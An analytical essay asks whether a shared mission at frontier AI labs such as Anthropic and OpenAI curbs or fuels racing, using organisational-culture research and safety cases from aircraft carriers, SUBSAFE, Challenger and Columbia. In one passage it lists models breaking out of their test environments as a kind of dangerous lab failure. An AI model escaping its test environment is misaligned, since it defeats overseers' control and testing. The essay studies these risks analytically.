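# Whether a shared mission makes AI labs safer or more dangerous

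## What a shared mission is and the two arguments about it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train some of the most capable AI models in the world. Several of them hire and keep people who believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, that it could end in catastrophe, and that their employer should still be one of the companies building it. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some observers expect these beliefs to make a lab more careful than an ordinary company, because its staff want something other than money. Others expect them to make it less careful, because people who think the future of the world depends on their work may put up with a great deal to build AGI first.

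Anthropic is the clearest case. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several former employees, the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also cited personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The dispute divided people with a common purpose into two companies that pursued it in competition with each other. Most of Anthropic's early recruits came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy experts who work on preventing harm from AI. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

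### Mission and culture

A shared mission is a purpose beyond profit that most people in an organisation accept and use to judge its decisions. A company's published purpose is a shared mission only if an engineer who thinks a release is premature can appeal to it in a meeting and expect colleagues to weigh it seriously.

The labs' published missions are similar. OpenAI's is "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). Anthropic's is to "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI", according to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Google DeepMind's is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

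Mission statements are easy to overinterpret, and OpenAI's deletion of "safely" from its own is weak evidence that the company now cares less about safety. In its tax forms for 2022, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Fletcher School. A form it filed in late 2025 has the present wording, without "safely". Gioino (2026) connects the deletion with OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company and reports concern that safety will now count for less. That may happen, but OpenAI had already used almost the same wording as the present version in its 2018 Charter, where it followed the sentence with a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

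Culture differs from mission. *Parsing organizational culture* (Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes how widely members agree about the organisation's norms, how forcefully they hold a particular norm, and what that norm prescribes. In a strong culture, members agree on many norms and hold the one or two most important ones forcefully. If they hold norms forcefully but don't agree on them, the organisation consists of "warring factions". If everybody knows what management values but nobody cares much about it, the culture is "vacuous".

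The strength of a culture is therefore separate from its content. A whole staff can agree on "ship fast" or on "report every error". A strong culture also doesn't have to make people behave alike. Chatman and colleagues give the example of the chip maker Intel, where nonconformity was itself a shared norm and the former chief executive Andy Grove praised "ferocious arguing and disagreement about ideas". A common objection to the AI labs is that people who believe the same things will stop contradicting one another. Whether they do depends at least partly on whether they all value disagreement.

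### Goal, forecast and strategy

Staff who all "believe in the mission" may share a goal (AI should go well for humanity), a forecast (AGI is near) or a strategy (their own lab must stay at the frontier). Anthropic committed itself to all three in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wanted better techniques for making AI safe. It expected AI to have very large effects "perhaps in the coming decade", reasoning that the computation going into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year and that more computation predictably yields more capable models. It also held that safety research needs frontier models, because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Askell and colleagues call this position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at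 the frontier than to leave it to others.

These beliefs come as a package at Anthropic, but nothing in logic holds them together, and each can pull against the rest.

Pursuing the goal can mean stepping aside for another lab. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Someone devoted to the goal could be glad to see a careful rival win, which would be hard for someone devoted to the strategy of staying at the cutting edge.

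The forecast supports both hurry and delay. In June 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company warned about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human work in the loop. It wanted labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if that began, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported. Five months later Jasmine Sun of The New York Times, whom The Week's *Anthropic* quotes, expected the company to spend the money from its stock market listing on computing power "to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do". Both courses make sense for people who think RSI is near. The choice between them turns on whether one expects the rivals to stop too. (Somebody with the same goal who expected AGI in forty years would see little reason for either.)

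People can reject the strategy while keeping everything else. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that the company was reckless to go on developing advanced AI. In November he spoke at a demonstration outside its headquarters, where, Nolan reports, more than 100 protesters demanded a ban on RSI. Coxon disagrees with the strategy, but he seems to fear much the same future as the colleagues he left.

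### How a common outlook arises

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations drift toward uniformity through a cycle. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises it: people apply where they expect to find others like themselves, the organisation picks applicants who resemble its members, and those who don't fit leave. What newcomers learn after they arrive can also make them more alike. All of this is visible at Anthropic. Its recruiting page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, addresses people "drawn to hard problems with real stakes" who want powerful AI to go well. Its first hires came largely from circles that already worried about AI. New employees are given a list of company values, one of which is "Put the mission first". People who lose faith in the strategy, like Coxon, leave, and the company itself was founded by people who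 left OpenAI for similar reasons.

The general evidence for Schneider's cycle is mixed. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues examined about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers within an organisation resembled one another in personality. Tests of the cycle's separate steps have supported it less. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who held offers from the same two organisations and accepted one or the other. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relation between personality fit and staying. These studies all concern personality, though, and what matters at a lab is belief. A recruiter can ask about beliefs in an interview, and colleagues can change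 them in conversation, so the cycle probably works better on opinions about AGI than on personality, although no study cited here tests that.

### The two arguments

The first argument is that shared commitment leads to restraint, which means giving up revenue, speed or a release for the sake of safety when no law requires it.

1. Most people at the lab care more about AI going well than about money or standing, and they judge the lab's decisions accordingly.
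2. Such people will bear a cost when safety calls for it, so the leaders can delay a product or turn down revenue without a revolt or an exodus.
3. People who trust one another's motives can talk openly inside the lab and keep quiet outside it, so dangerous methods are less likely to reach careless hands.
4. If several labs hold similar convictions, each has some reason to believe that the others want to avoid the same disaster. A coordinated pause, in which each lab stops on condition that the others do, then becomes possible.
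5. Therefore a lab with a shared mission will have fewer dangerous failures, and it will help to slow the field when slowing matters.

The second argument is that shared urgency leads to racing (speeding up development or cutting safety work to avoid falling behind a rival) and to silence.

1. Most people at the lab expect AGI soon and think that whoever builds it first will have a large say in how it turns out.
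2. They also think that their own lab is more careful than its rivals.
3. Falling behind therefore looks to them like a harm to the world, and going faster like a duty. Safety work that takes months has to compete with that duty.
4. Rivals who believe the same about themselves speed up in reply, and this makes the urgency look justified.
5. Inside the lab, a colleague who doubts the forecast or the strategy seems to doubt the goal. Doubters fall silent or leave, and those who stay agree with one another even more.
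6. Therefore the lab takes larger risks and notices its mistakes later, and the field as a whole moves faster.

The labs have at least said they favour most of what the first argument predicts. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the company's mission as the source of trust among its staff and "the final arbiter in our decisions". OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its research on raising capabilities. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

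Testimony also supports the second argument. According to Sun, Dario Amodei is convinced that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on his company reaching superintelligence before less responsible competitors. A former employee told Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post that many of the staff consider it "responsible" for the firm "to acquire more power", because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. This reasoning is weakest where it relies on a lab's belief that it is more careful than its competitors, since every lab can believe it is the most careful and at most one can be right.

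The two arguments are compatible. The first rests mostly on the shared goal and the second on the shared forecast and strategy, so both may well apply to a lab whose staff share all three. Anthropic's company value "Put the mission first" could support either argument. Anthropic says a common purpose "allows us to act swiftly together", and staff could do that to halt a training run or to finish one before a competitor does.

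Executives at the labs answer the second argument by saying that speed and safety conflict less than it assumes. According to Fortune (2026), they say that more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend, most of the time, and they hope such models will work out how to make later ones safe. If they are right, a lab gives up little safety by hurrying. But the same article notes that when a more powerful model does something users didn't intend, the consequences can be worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called a race toward RSI risky, just after restating the executives' hope.

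### Two yardsticks

"Safer" can refer to the lab or to the world. A lab is safer if it has fewer dangerous failures, such as models that break out of their test environments, stolen models, or releases that help someone carry out an attack. The test for the world is whether the lab's existence slows or speeds up the whole field.

A lab can have a spotless safety record and still leave everyone else less time to prepare. Suppose a company tests every model patiently and never has an accident. Its products sell well, so investors and rivals conclude that they can make a fortune by building something similar, and development speeds up. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in 2023, when it wrote that it had to avoid safety research that hastens the deployment of dangerous technology, but also avoid so much caution that careful researchers only ever study systems far behind the frontier. Three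 years later, Askell and colleagues described commercial success as "central to our mission" because it pays for frontier research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms.

Much of the disagreement over Anthropic comes from people judging it by different standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Someone could believe this and still think its safety team is the best in the industry. The company's spokesperson answered that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety. The main sign of this would be fewer failures at other labs, and it could happen even if AI development sped up.

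The second yardstick is much harder to apply because it requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and pushed just as hard there, or its investors might have put their money into something else. The phrase "coming regardless" in the calculated bet obscures this question. A leading lab helps determine how soon powerful AI comes, but if the phrase were strictly true, no lab could affect the pace and the second yardstick would always show zero effect.

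### Why the evidence is thin

There are only a handful of frontier labs, and they are not independent cases, because people from one founded another. They also differ in age, wealth, ownership and products, so if the lab with the most fervent staff has the fewest accidents, fervour is only one of several possible causes. Nobody can rerun the industry's history with the same companies and less fervour. The worst failures may happen only once, if at all, so there would be few to count.

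Almost every witness also has a stake. Employees own shares, and nearly all of Anthropic's employees are now millionaires, according to The Week. People who resigned have a decision to justify. Nolan's account of how the company's culture has changed draws on three former employees and two people familiar with the company, out of a workforce of thousands. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development" in expecting rapid progress. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and persistent critic of the labs, said of Anthropic's June 2026 call for a slowdown that the company was talking about an option it did not plan to take. He called this "cost-free" rhetoric, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. He may be wrong about the motive, which no outsider can see, but his complaint suggests how to sort the evidence.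 Holding back a product while a rival sells one, or refusing a contract, is better evidence of a lab's convictions than any statement of them, because the lab gives up revenue.

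## What management research found about firms with strong cultures

There are too few frontier labs to compare statistically, but management researchers have compared hundreds of ordinary companies to find out whether a firm does better when its people agree with one another. On the whole, agreement seems to help people carry out a plan but also to make them slower to discover that the plan is wrong. Which effect is stronger depends on what they agree about and how fast their industry changes.

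### Why agreement changes behaviour

In 1996 Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman described organisational culture as a system of social control, in which colleagues do for one another most of what a manager does under formal control. The manager writes a rule, checks whether people follow it, and rewards or punishes them. Chatman and colleagues later wrote that members' willingness to tell one another when they fall short of a norm is a practical sign that the norm is strong enough to work this way.

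Social control works in situations that no rule-writer foresaw, and these are common in AI research. An engineer who sees a model behave strangely at midnight may have no rule to follow, but she probably knows what her colleagues would think if she ignored it. Social control enforces bad norms just as well. If her colleagues mostly admire people who finish on time, she will probably go home without investigating.

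In *Culture Clash* (2010), a theoretical paper about mergers, the economist Eric Van den Steen modeled the effects of shared beliefs and values, which he calls "culture". In the model, managers who share beliefs with their employees delegate more and monitor less. The employees work harder, coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time lobbying their superiors. But everybody experiments less and collects less information. Both the benefits and the drawbacks arise because a manager who thinks her subordinate sees a problem as she does expects him to choose what she would have chosen, so she has little reason to check.

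An example shows why agreement makes information less valuable. Suppose a project is worth 1 if the team picks the right one of two methods and 0 otherwise. The manager is 90 per cent sure that method A is right, but an employee will make the choice. If the employee also favours A, the manager expects 0.9 without a test and 1 with a perfectly reliable one, so the test is worth 0.1 to her. If the employee favours B and only evidence will change his mind, she expects 0.1 without the test and 1 with it, so the test is worth 0.9 to her. The employee wants the test too, because he expects it to prove him right. Agreement therefore removes most of the demand for evidence without making anyone more likely to be right.

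An evaluation of a new AI model for dangerous abilities is a test of this kind. If everyone on a release team already thinks the model is harmless, they will think a quick evaluation is enough. If they need the consent of one sceptic, they have a reason to run a thorough one. Unlike the people in Roland Bénabou's model of collective denial, nobody in this example is irrational or self-deceiving, so hiring clever and honest staff does not solve the problem.

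The model takes agreement as given. Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* offers a reason for it. When results depend on making correct decisions, people prefer colleagues who share their assumptions because they trust such colleagues to "do the right thing", not because they like people who resemble themselves. If so, this preference should be strongest where people think decisions matter most. Someone who believes that a mistake at work could kill everybody will care a great deal about whether their colleagues believe it too.

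People can also appear to agree more than they do. Li and Van den Steen (2020), in *Birds of a Feather*, start from the fact that people cannot observe one another's beliefs and have to infer them from behaviour. Where members want to work with fellow believers, this can lead people to enforce norms they disagree with, because an employee who lets a breach pass might look like someone who doesn't belong. So an outsider who sees a lab's staff defending its strategy to one another can't tell how many of them are convinced by it.

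### March's simulation of learning

Experimenting less does little harm in a single decision, but the effects accumulate. March (1991) showed in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* how an organisation can end up knowing less because it teaches its members too quickly.

He used "exploration" to mean search, experiment and risk-taking, and "exploitation" to mean refining and efficiently using what already works. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same money and people. Organisations tend to favour exploitation because its returns are more certain and come sooner, and practice makes the familiar activity even more rewarding. People can become so good at an inferior method that switching to a better one they have little experience with never seems worthwhile.

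March built a simple simulation of how this happens. His imaginary organisation has 50 members and a "code" that represents its official beliefs. The world consists of 30 facts, each randomly set to 1 or −1. On each fact, a member believes 1, believes −1, or has no opinion (0). Members start with random beliefs, and the code starts with no opinions. Nobody observes the world directly. Two kinds of learning take place in each period.

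1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code contains an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability *p*₁. This number is the speed of socialisation.
2. The code changes to reflect the views of the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code about a fact, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*. Here *p*₂ is the rate at which the code learns, and *k* is the number of dissenters in the group minus the number of members who side with the code. With *p*₂ at 0.5, a margin of one gives a 50 per cent chance of a switch, and a margin of three gives 87.5 per cent.

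Members and code grow more alike until they all hold the same belief about every fact, whether that belief is true or false. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and measured how many facts the organisation got right in the end. Slow socialisation led to more knowledge than fast. By far the best results came from a code that learned quickly from members who learned slowly.

This happens because the code can improve only through members whose beliefs differ from it. A member who adopts the code at once usually gains, since it is on average closer to the truth than her own beliefs. But she also gives up any correct belief that the code does not yet include. When socialisation is fast, members lose these beliefs before the organisation can use them.

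March then mixed fast learners (*p*₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (*p*₁ = 0.1). For any given average speed, the mixed organisation ended up knowing more than one in which everybody learned at the same rate. Before the beliefs converged, most of the gain from variety came from the slow learners but went to the fast ones, so nobody has a selfish reason to be a slow learner. If this is true of real organisations, one that wants doubters will have to protect or reward them.

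Turnover is another source of variety. In the simulation, newcomers arrive with random beliefs and know less than the people they replace, so turnover directly lowers the average member's knowledge, but it also gives the code new people to learn from. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more features of real organisations to the simulation, reports that a low level of turnover helps and reduces the harm from fast socialisation. It also reports large gains from unconstrained experimentation, provided there isn't too much of it.

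Under these rules, both kinds of learning stop once everybody agrees, because each depends on differences in belief. If a fact then flips from 1 to −1, everyone in the organisation will go on believing what used to be true until somebody joins who believes otherwise.

A frontier lab is in a worse position than the simulated organisation in at least two ways. In the simulation, everyone is equally likely to leave and newcomers' beliefs are random. A lab that recruits believers and loses doubters, as Anthropic lost Jacob Coxon, gets much less variety from turnover. Even thousands of new employees bring few new opinions if recruiters chose them for the opinions they already held. The simulation also assumes that the organisation somehow learns from the people who are right more often. No lab has a record of past cases against which to score its staff's judgements about whether a highly capable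 model will escape human control.

*Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) changes March's simulation to let members learn directly from one another and to include knowledge that nobody can write down in a code. It reports results that both qualify and extend the original conclusions. Real colleagues talk to one another, so the best speed of socialisation in March's simulation isn't a guide to the best speed at a company. His central point seems more likely to apply to real companies, because people who already agree about something have little to teach one another about it.

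### Profit and growth in strong-culture firms

Much of the statistical work goes back to John Kotter and James Heskett, who published a study of 207 large American firms in 1992. They asked people outside each firm whether its managers commonly spoke of the company's "style", whether it had made its values known and tried to get managers to follow them, and whether it had long-standing policies beyond those of the current chief executive. Firms with higher scores did somewhat better on average. But these questions measure a firm's reputation in its industry for a distinctive and settled way of doing things. Chatman and colleagues point out that the questions do not directly measure agreement inside the firm.

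In 2002 Jesper Sørensen reanalysed the data to see how much each firm's performance varied from year to year. Firms with strong cultures performed more steadily than others in stable industries, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones. He reasoned that shared goals make people more consistent and better motivated, which helps a firm improve its existing routines but doesn't help it replace them. Chatman and colleagues describe his finding more harshly, as showing less reliable and ultimately weaker results in turbulent conditions. In his own summary of the evidence, Sørensen claims only that the benefit to reliability disappears.

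Chatman and colleagues suspected that whether agreement helps a firm depends on the content of its culture. They asked alumni of three business schools, all employed at large American technology firms, to sort 54 statements such as "fast moving" and "being precise" by how well they described their employer. They measured consensus by how similar the answers within a firm were. They used a group of related statements to measure the strength of each firm's adaptability norm, roughly a willingness to experiment and take chances. For the 39 firms with enough answers, they compared the culture in 2009 with financial results in 2012, controlling for each firm's size, sector and earlier results.

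Greater consensus was associated with better results in firms with a strong adaptability norm and worse results in firms with a weak one. The coefficient for the combination of consensus and adaptability was 0.30 for net income, 0.20 for revenue and 0.34 for operating cash flow, though the last was only marginally significant. These coefficients are standardised, so they express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely firms differ. For revenue, they imply that one standard deviation more consensus went with a gain of about 0.22 standard deviations in a firm well above average in adaptability, and a loss of about 0.18 in a firm equally far below. For net income, the same calculation gives an effect near zero in the less adaptable firms. The benefit of consensus in adaptable firms is therefore better established than its harm in less adaptable ones.

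Firms with high consensus and a strong adaptability norm reported the most internal conflict, yet they also tended to do best financially. The test was exploratory and the effect was small. Where consensus was low, a strong adaptability norm was associated with worse results. Chatman and colleagues suggest that people who agree about how their company works can treat conflict as useful, while people who don't are more likely to see it as office politics.

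These findings come from 39 firms during three unusual years after a financial crisis. Of the people who described the firms, 70 per cent had an MBA and only 7 per cent worked in research and development. The researchers checked whether success might have produced the culture rather than the other way round. Earlier financial results predicted the combination of consensus and adaptability in only one of nine tests, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule out a third factor that caused both.

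Kotrba, Gillespie and colleagues (2012), in *Do consistent corporate cultures have better business performance?*, had a larger sample and got a less straightforward result. They used survey answers from 88,879 people at 137 listed companies, collected between 1995 and 2005. They defined consistency as the extent to which employees said their company had shared core values, reached agreement and coordinated well. Consistency alone predicted little about business performance, so they examined it in combination with a clear mission, adaptability, and involvement, meaning that employees feel committed and have a say in decisions.

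They used three measures of success. The market-to-book ratio is the market value of a company's shares divided by the value of its equity in the accounts, so it partly reflects what investors expect. Sales growth is the yearly increase in sales. Return on assets is profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. The table gives one example for each measure, again in standardised coefficients.

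| Measure of success | Other trait | Effect of consistency where the trait is strong | Effect of consistency where the trait is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-to-book ratio, first year after the survey | Clear mission | +0.18 | −0.33 |
| Sales growth, second to third year | Involvement | +0.30 | −0.45 |
| Return on assets, first year | Adaptability | +0.04 | +0.57 |

Each measure showed the same pattern with the other two traits. Agreement was associated with high valuations and growth only in companies that had other strengths. In companies without them, it was associated with low valuations and slow growth, but with high profits relative to assets. Kotrba and colleagues suggest that a company can make good money for a while by ignoring changes in its market, but that this will hurt it later. Their data end two to three years after each survey, too early to confirm the later harm.

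It also seems that no agreement can be better than misplaced agreement. Companies weak in both consistency and the other trait did relatively well on valuation and growth, apparently better than companies that were consistent but weak in the other trait. One shouldn't lean too heavily on any of these numbers, though. The effects on valuation and growth were absent in other years, and the statistical models explained only about 10 to 18 per cent of the differences between companies. Lindsey Kotrba worked for Denison Consulting, and Daniel Denison, another of the authors, had developed the survey, so they had an interest in showing that it predicts success. (They did report the result on return on assets, which contradicted their hypothesis.)

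"Mission" in this study means clear direction, goals and vision. A cigarette company with a precise sales target and an exciting plan for reaching it could score highly. The study therefore supports the idea that agreement works better when people know the company's direction and goals, but it provides little evidence about a purpose beyond profit.

In *Duality in Diversity* (2020), Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava distinguished two kinds of cultural diversity within a company. Employees can differ from one another in how they see the culture, or a single employee can hold a wide range of ideas about it. Using employees' online reviews of nearly 500 listed firms, they found that differences between people went with lower profitability, while breadth within people went with more successful patenting and higher market valuations. If beliefs about AI work similarly, a lab's staff could coordinate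 well and still keep exploring, provided each of them took several possibilities seriously. They might all back the same strategy, for example, while each thinking there is a one-in-three chance that it is wrong.

### Proclaimed values and the influence of founders

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales asked in 2015 which parts of a culture are connected with a firm's performance. According to Chicago Booth's *Strong Corporate Culture Leads to Strong Performance*, they found that the values a firm proclaims appear irrelevant, but that firms performed better when employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical. By that standard, the labs' published missions are poor evidence, and reports that several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders are more informative.

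They also found that listed firms were less able to sustain integrity as a value. *Set in Stone*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Liu and colleagues, is more reassuring. They scored the language that managers of 6,917 companies used in conference calls with investors between 2002 and 2021 for five values: innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. Lasting differences between firms accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in the total score, and differences between chief executives for 13 per cent. Among chief executives who had moved between firms, the executive's share fell to 1 per cent.

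Early culture predicted later culture well. A score one standard deviation higher at the time of a firm's stock market listing was associated with a score 0.45 standard deviations higher afterwards. This association hardly weakened over time, though it did weaken somewhat in firms whose founders no longer served as chief executive or on the board. Li and colleagues give Uber as an example of how slowly a culture changes. The chief executive who replaced Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, acknowledged after a year that reform of the company's aggressive culture was going far more slowly than he had hoped.

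Part of the explanation is that people who do not fit tend to leave. Chief executives whose values did not match the firm's were more likely to leave within three years, and employees with mismatched values were more likely to quit. Because these findings concern values, they support Schneider's cycle of attraction, selection and attrition better than the mixed findings on personality do. The evidence is indirect, however. Li and colleagues inferred the executives' values from their surnames and the immigrant employees' values from their countries of origin, and neither method could be used to identify a researcher who has stopped believing in a lab's strategy.

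The main measure relies on what managers tell investors, which is very close to what Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales called proclaimed values. A company could repeat the same phrases for twenty years while its employees' behaviour changed completely. Li and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that culture scores from employees' online reviews are persistent too. They also found that these scores changed little around the time of a stock market listing.

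Both findings about listing could still be true. Integrity might decline while a combined score for five values stays level, or the firms that choose to list might already have differed from the rest. The research therefore gives no firm reason to expect either decline or continuity after Anthropic's own listing.

A persistent culture is an advantage only if the culture is good. *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, by Besley and Persson, presents a formal model in which two organisations with the same technology and market can settle into different cultures. Either culture can become entrenched, even if it no longer serves the organisation's purpose, and it returns after small disturbances. This might keep a lab founded by cautious people cautious under commercial pressure. It might also keep a lab committed to staying at the frontier long after the circumstances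 that justified that strategy have passed.

### From profits to catastrophes

These studies measured financial outcomes, and none counted accidents. A lab could do well on every measure in the year before a disaster, perhaps partly because it took the risks that led to the disaster.

This is a particular problem for the advice one might draw from Chatman and colleagues, that a firm in a fast-moving industry should combine agreement with adaptability. The adaptability norm that made agreement profitable in technology firms is nearly the opposite of what a safety team would ask for. "Risk taking", "fast moving" and "not being constrained by many rules" all count towards the norm, and "being careful" counts against it more heavily than any other statement in the survey.

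A lab needs people who notice that circumstances have changed and tell the others. Adaptability provides this, but a lab may be able to get it without the haste. In the same survey, "confronting conflict directly" was almost unrelated to adaptability, with a loading of 0.11 where 1 would be a perfect match. Apparently a company can encourage open argument without encouraging speed. It seems that a lab should want agreement combined with argument and caution, though none of these studies tests whether that combination would work.

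Sørensen's result is probably the most relevant to safety, because he studied how much firms' financial performance varied. Catastrophes are extreme outcomes, so a culture that narrowed the range of outcomes could make them rarer even if it didn't raise average profit. But strong cultures steadied performance only in stable industries, and AI is not one of them. Financial variability is a distant proxy for accidents, since a single mistake can ruin a company with steady earnings. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that unity by itself makes a frontier lab more reliable.

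Some of a lab's work changes much less than the industry around it. Guarding a model against thieves, reviewing who has access to it, and running a fixed set of checks before every release are similar tasks from month to month. A strong culture should help people do them without cutting corners, as it is supposed to in high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with few accidents. It may help less with working out what a new kind of model might be able to do, because last year's agreed answer may already be wrong, and the colleague who never quite accepted it may be the first to see why.

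## Strong cultures in organisations that run dangerous technology

Organisations that run warships, submarines and spacecraft provide a better test than profit figures of whether commitment to safety produces safe operation. Their crews and engineers usually care deeply about avoiding disaster, because it would kill them or their colleagues. Some of these organisations have excellent safety records and others have had catastrophes, so caring can't explain the difference.

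### Shared premises on the flight deck

In 1987 the psychologist Karl Weick argued, in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, that some organisations cannot learn by trial and error because their first error might be catastrophic. They can't run everything from the top either, because trouble develops too fast. But if every crew improvises, one crew's solution may endanger another. Weick's answer was to centralise first and decentralise afterwards. The organisation trains people until they reason from the same premises, then lets them decide on the spot, so that their decisions fit together without supervision.

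*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes a culture of this kind on US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier launches and lands jets on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Much of the crew is very young, and nearly everyone aboard moves on within a few years. During flight operations, authority shifts from the senior officer to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt operations without asking first if he sees danger, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong.

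Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event" because nothing happens when people do the work well, which makes it easy to conclude that the work was unnecessary. Carrier crews resist that conclusion because they share the premise that somebody is making a mistake right now. They listen in on one another's radio traffic, repeat checks that a colleague has just done, and walk the deck in a line looking for loose objects. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later told the story of a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. His superiors diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found it, and commended him at a ceremony the next day.

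A carrier's crew all believe they should check even when they agree, so agreement does not reduce checking among them as it does among the like-minded managers and employees in Van den Steen's model.

There are two reasons for caution about these studies. The researchers chose organisations that already looked reliable, and did not compare them with accident-prone ones that might have had the same habits. Carriers also repeat the same operation thousands of times, and a bad landing is obvious within seconds. A lab that trains a new kind of model every few months gets much less practice and much slower feedback.

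### Written proof and independent authority

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed. The shipyard had tested a sample of such joints with ultrasound and found about 14 per cent below standard, but sent the ship back to sea without testing the rest.

The Navy responded with a programme called SUBSAFE, which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). It covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what brings the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. For these it requires "objective quality evidence", a recorded fact from a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. If the record for a weld is missing, inspectors treat the weld as unproven, however good the welder was.

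SUBSAFE also divides authority. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager can choose only among those. A third group checks that the evidence exists. Some auditors come from other shipyards, and staff attend yearly training about the loss of the Thresher.

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. Better submarine design may explain part of the improvement, but the record is still remarkable. SUBSAFE has a strong culture, and probably needs one, since people who did not believe in the paperwork would soon fill it in without looking. But under its rules, nobody's conviction counts as proof that a submarine is safe.

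### How committed engineers came to accept a known fault

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. The fault was in the joints of the booster rockets, where two rubber rings, a primary and a backup, were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study of the decision to launch expecting to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules.

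1. In tests in 1977 the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. Engineers at NASA and at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, disagreed about how much this mattered. They did more tests, changed some parts, and agreed that the joint would hold.
2. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded a primary ring. They investigated, and their tests indicated that a ring would seal even with considerably more damage. They classed the erosion as an acceptable risk.
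3. Erosion appeared again in 1984, within the limits they had calculated. The damage therefore seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.
4. In 1985 gas blew past a primary ring after an unusually cold launch, and on a later flight a primary ring failed and the backup eroded. The engineers began work on a better joint. NASA imposed a formal bar on launching and then waived it flight by flight, since the backup had held.
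5. On the evening before the Challenger launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their data, which were untidy, because gas had also passed a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves and withdrew the advice.

Vaughan named this process the "normalization of deviance". The engineers always compared new damage with the damage they had last accepted, so they drifted far from the original design without taking a step that looked reckless to them. More sincerity would not have helped much, but it might have helped to require approval for each departure from the design from someone outside the group who had not been there for the previous ones. But Vaughan's account is probably too kind to the managers. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his superiors in writing six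 months before the accident that the seals could cause a catastrophe with loss of life.

NASA's staff still remembered Challenger when they lost Columbia 17 years later. Foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing during launch in January 2003, and the damage destroyed the craft on its return on 1 February, killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that foam had come off on most flights, although the design did not allow for it, and that managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

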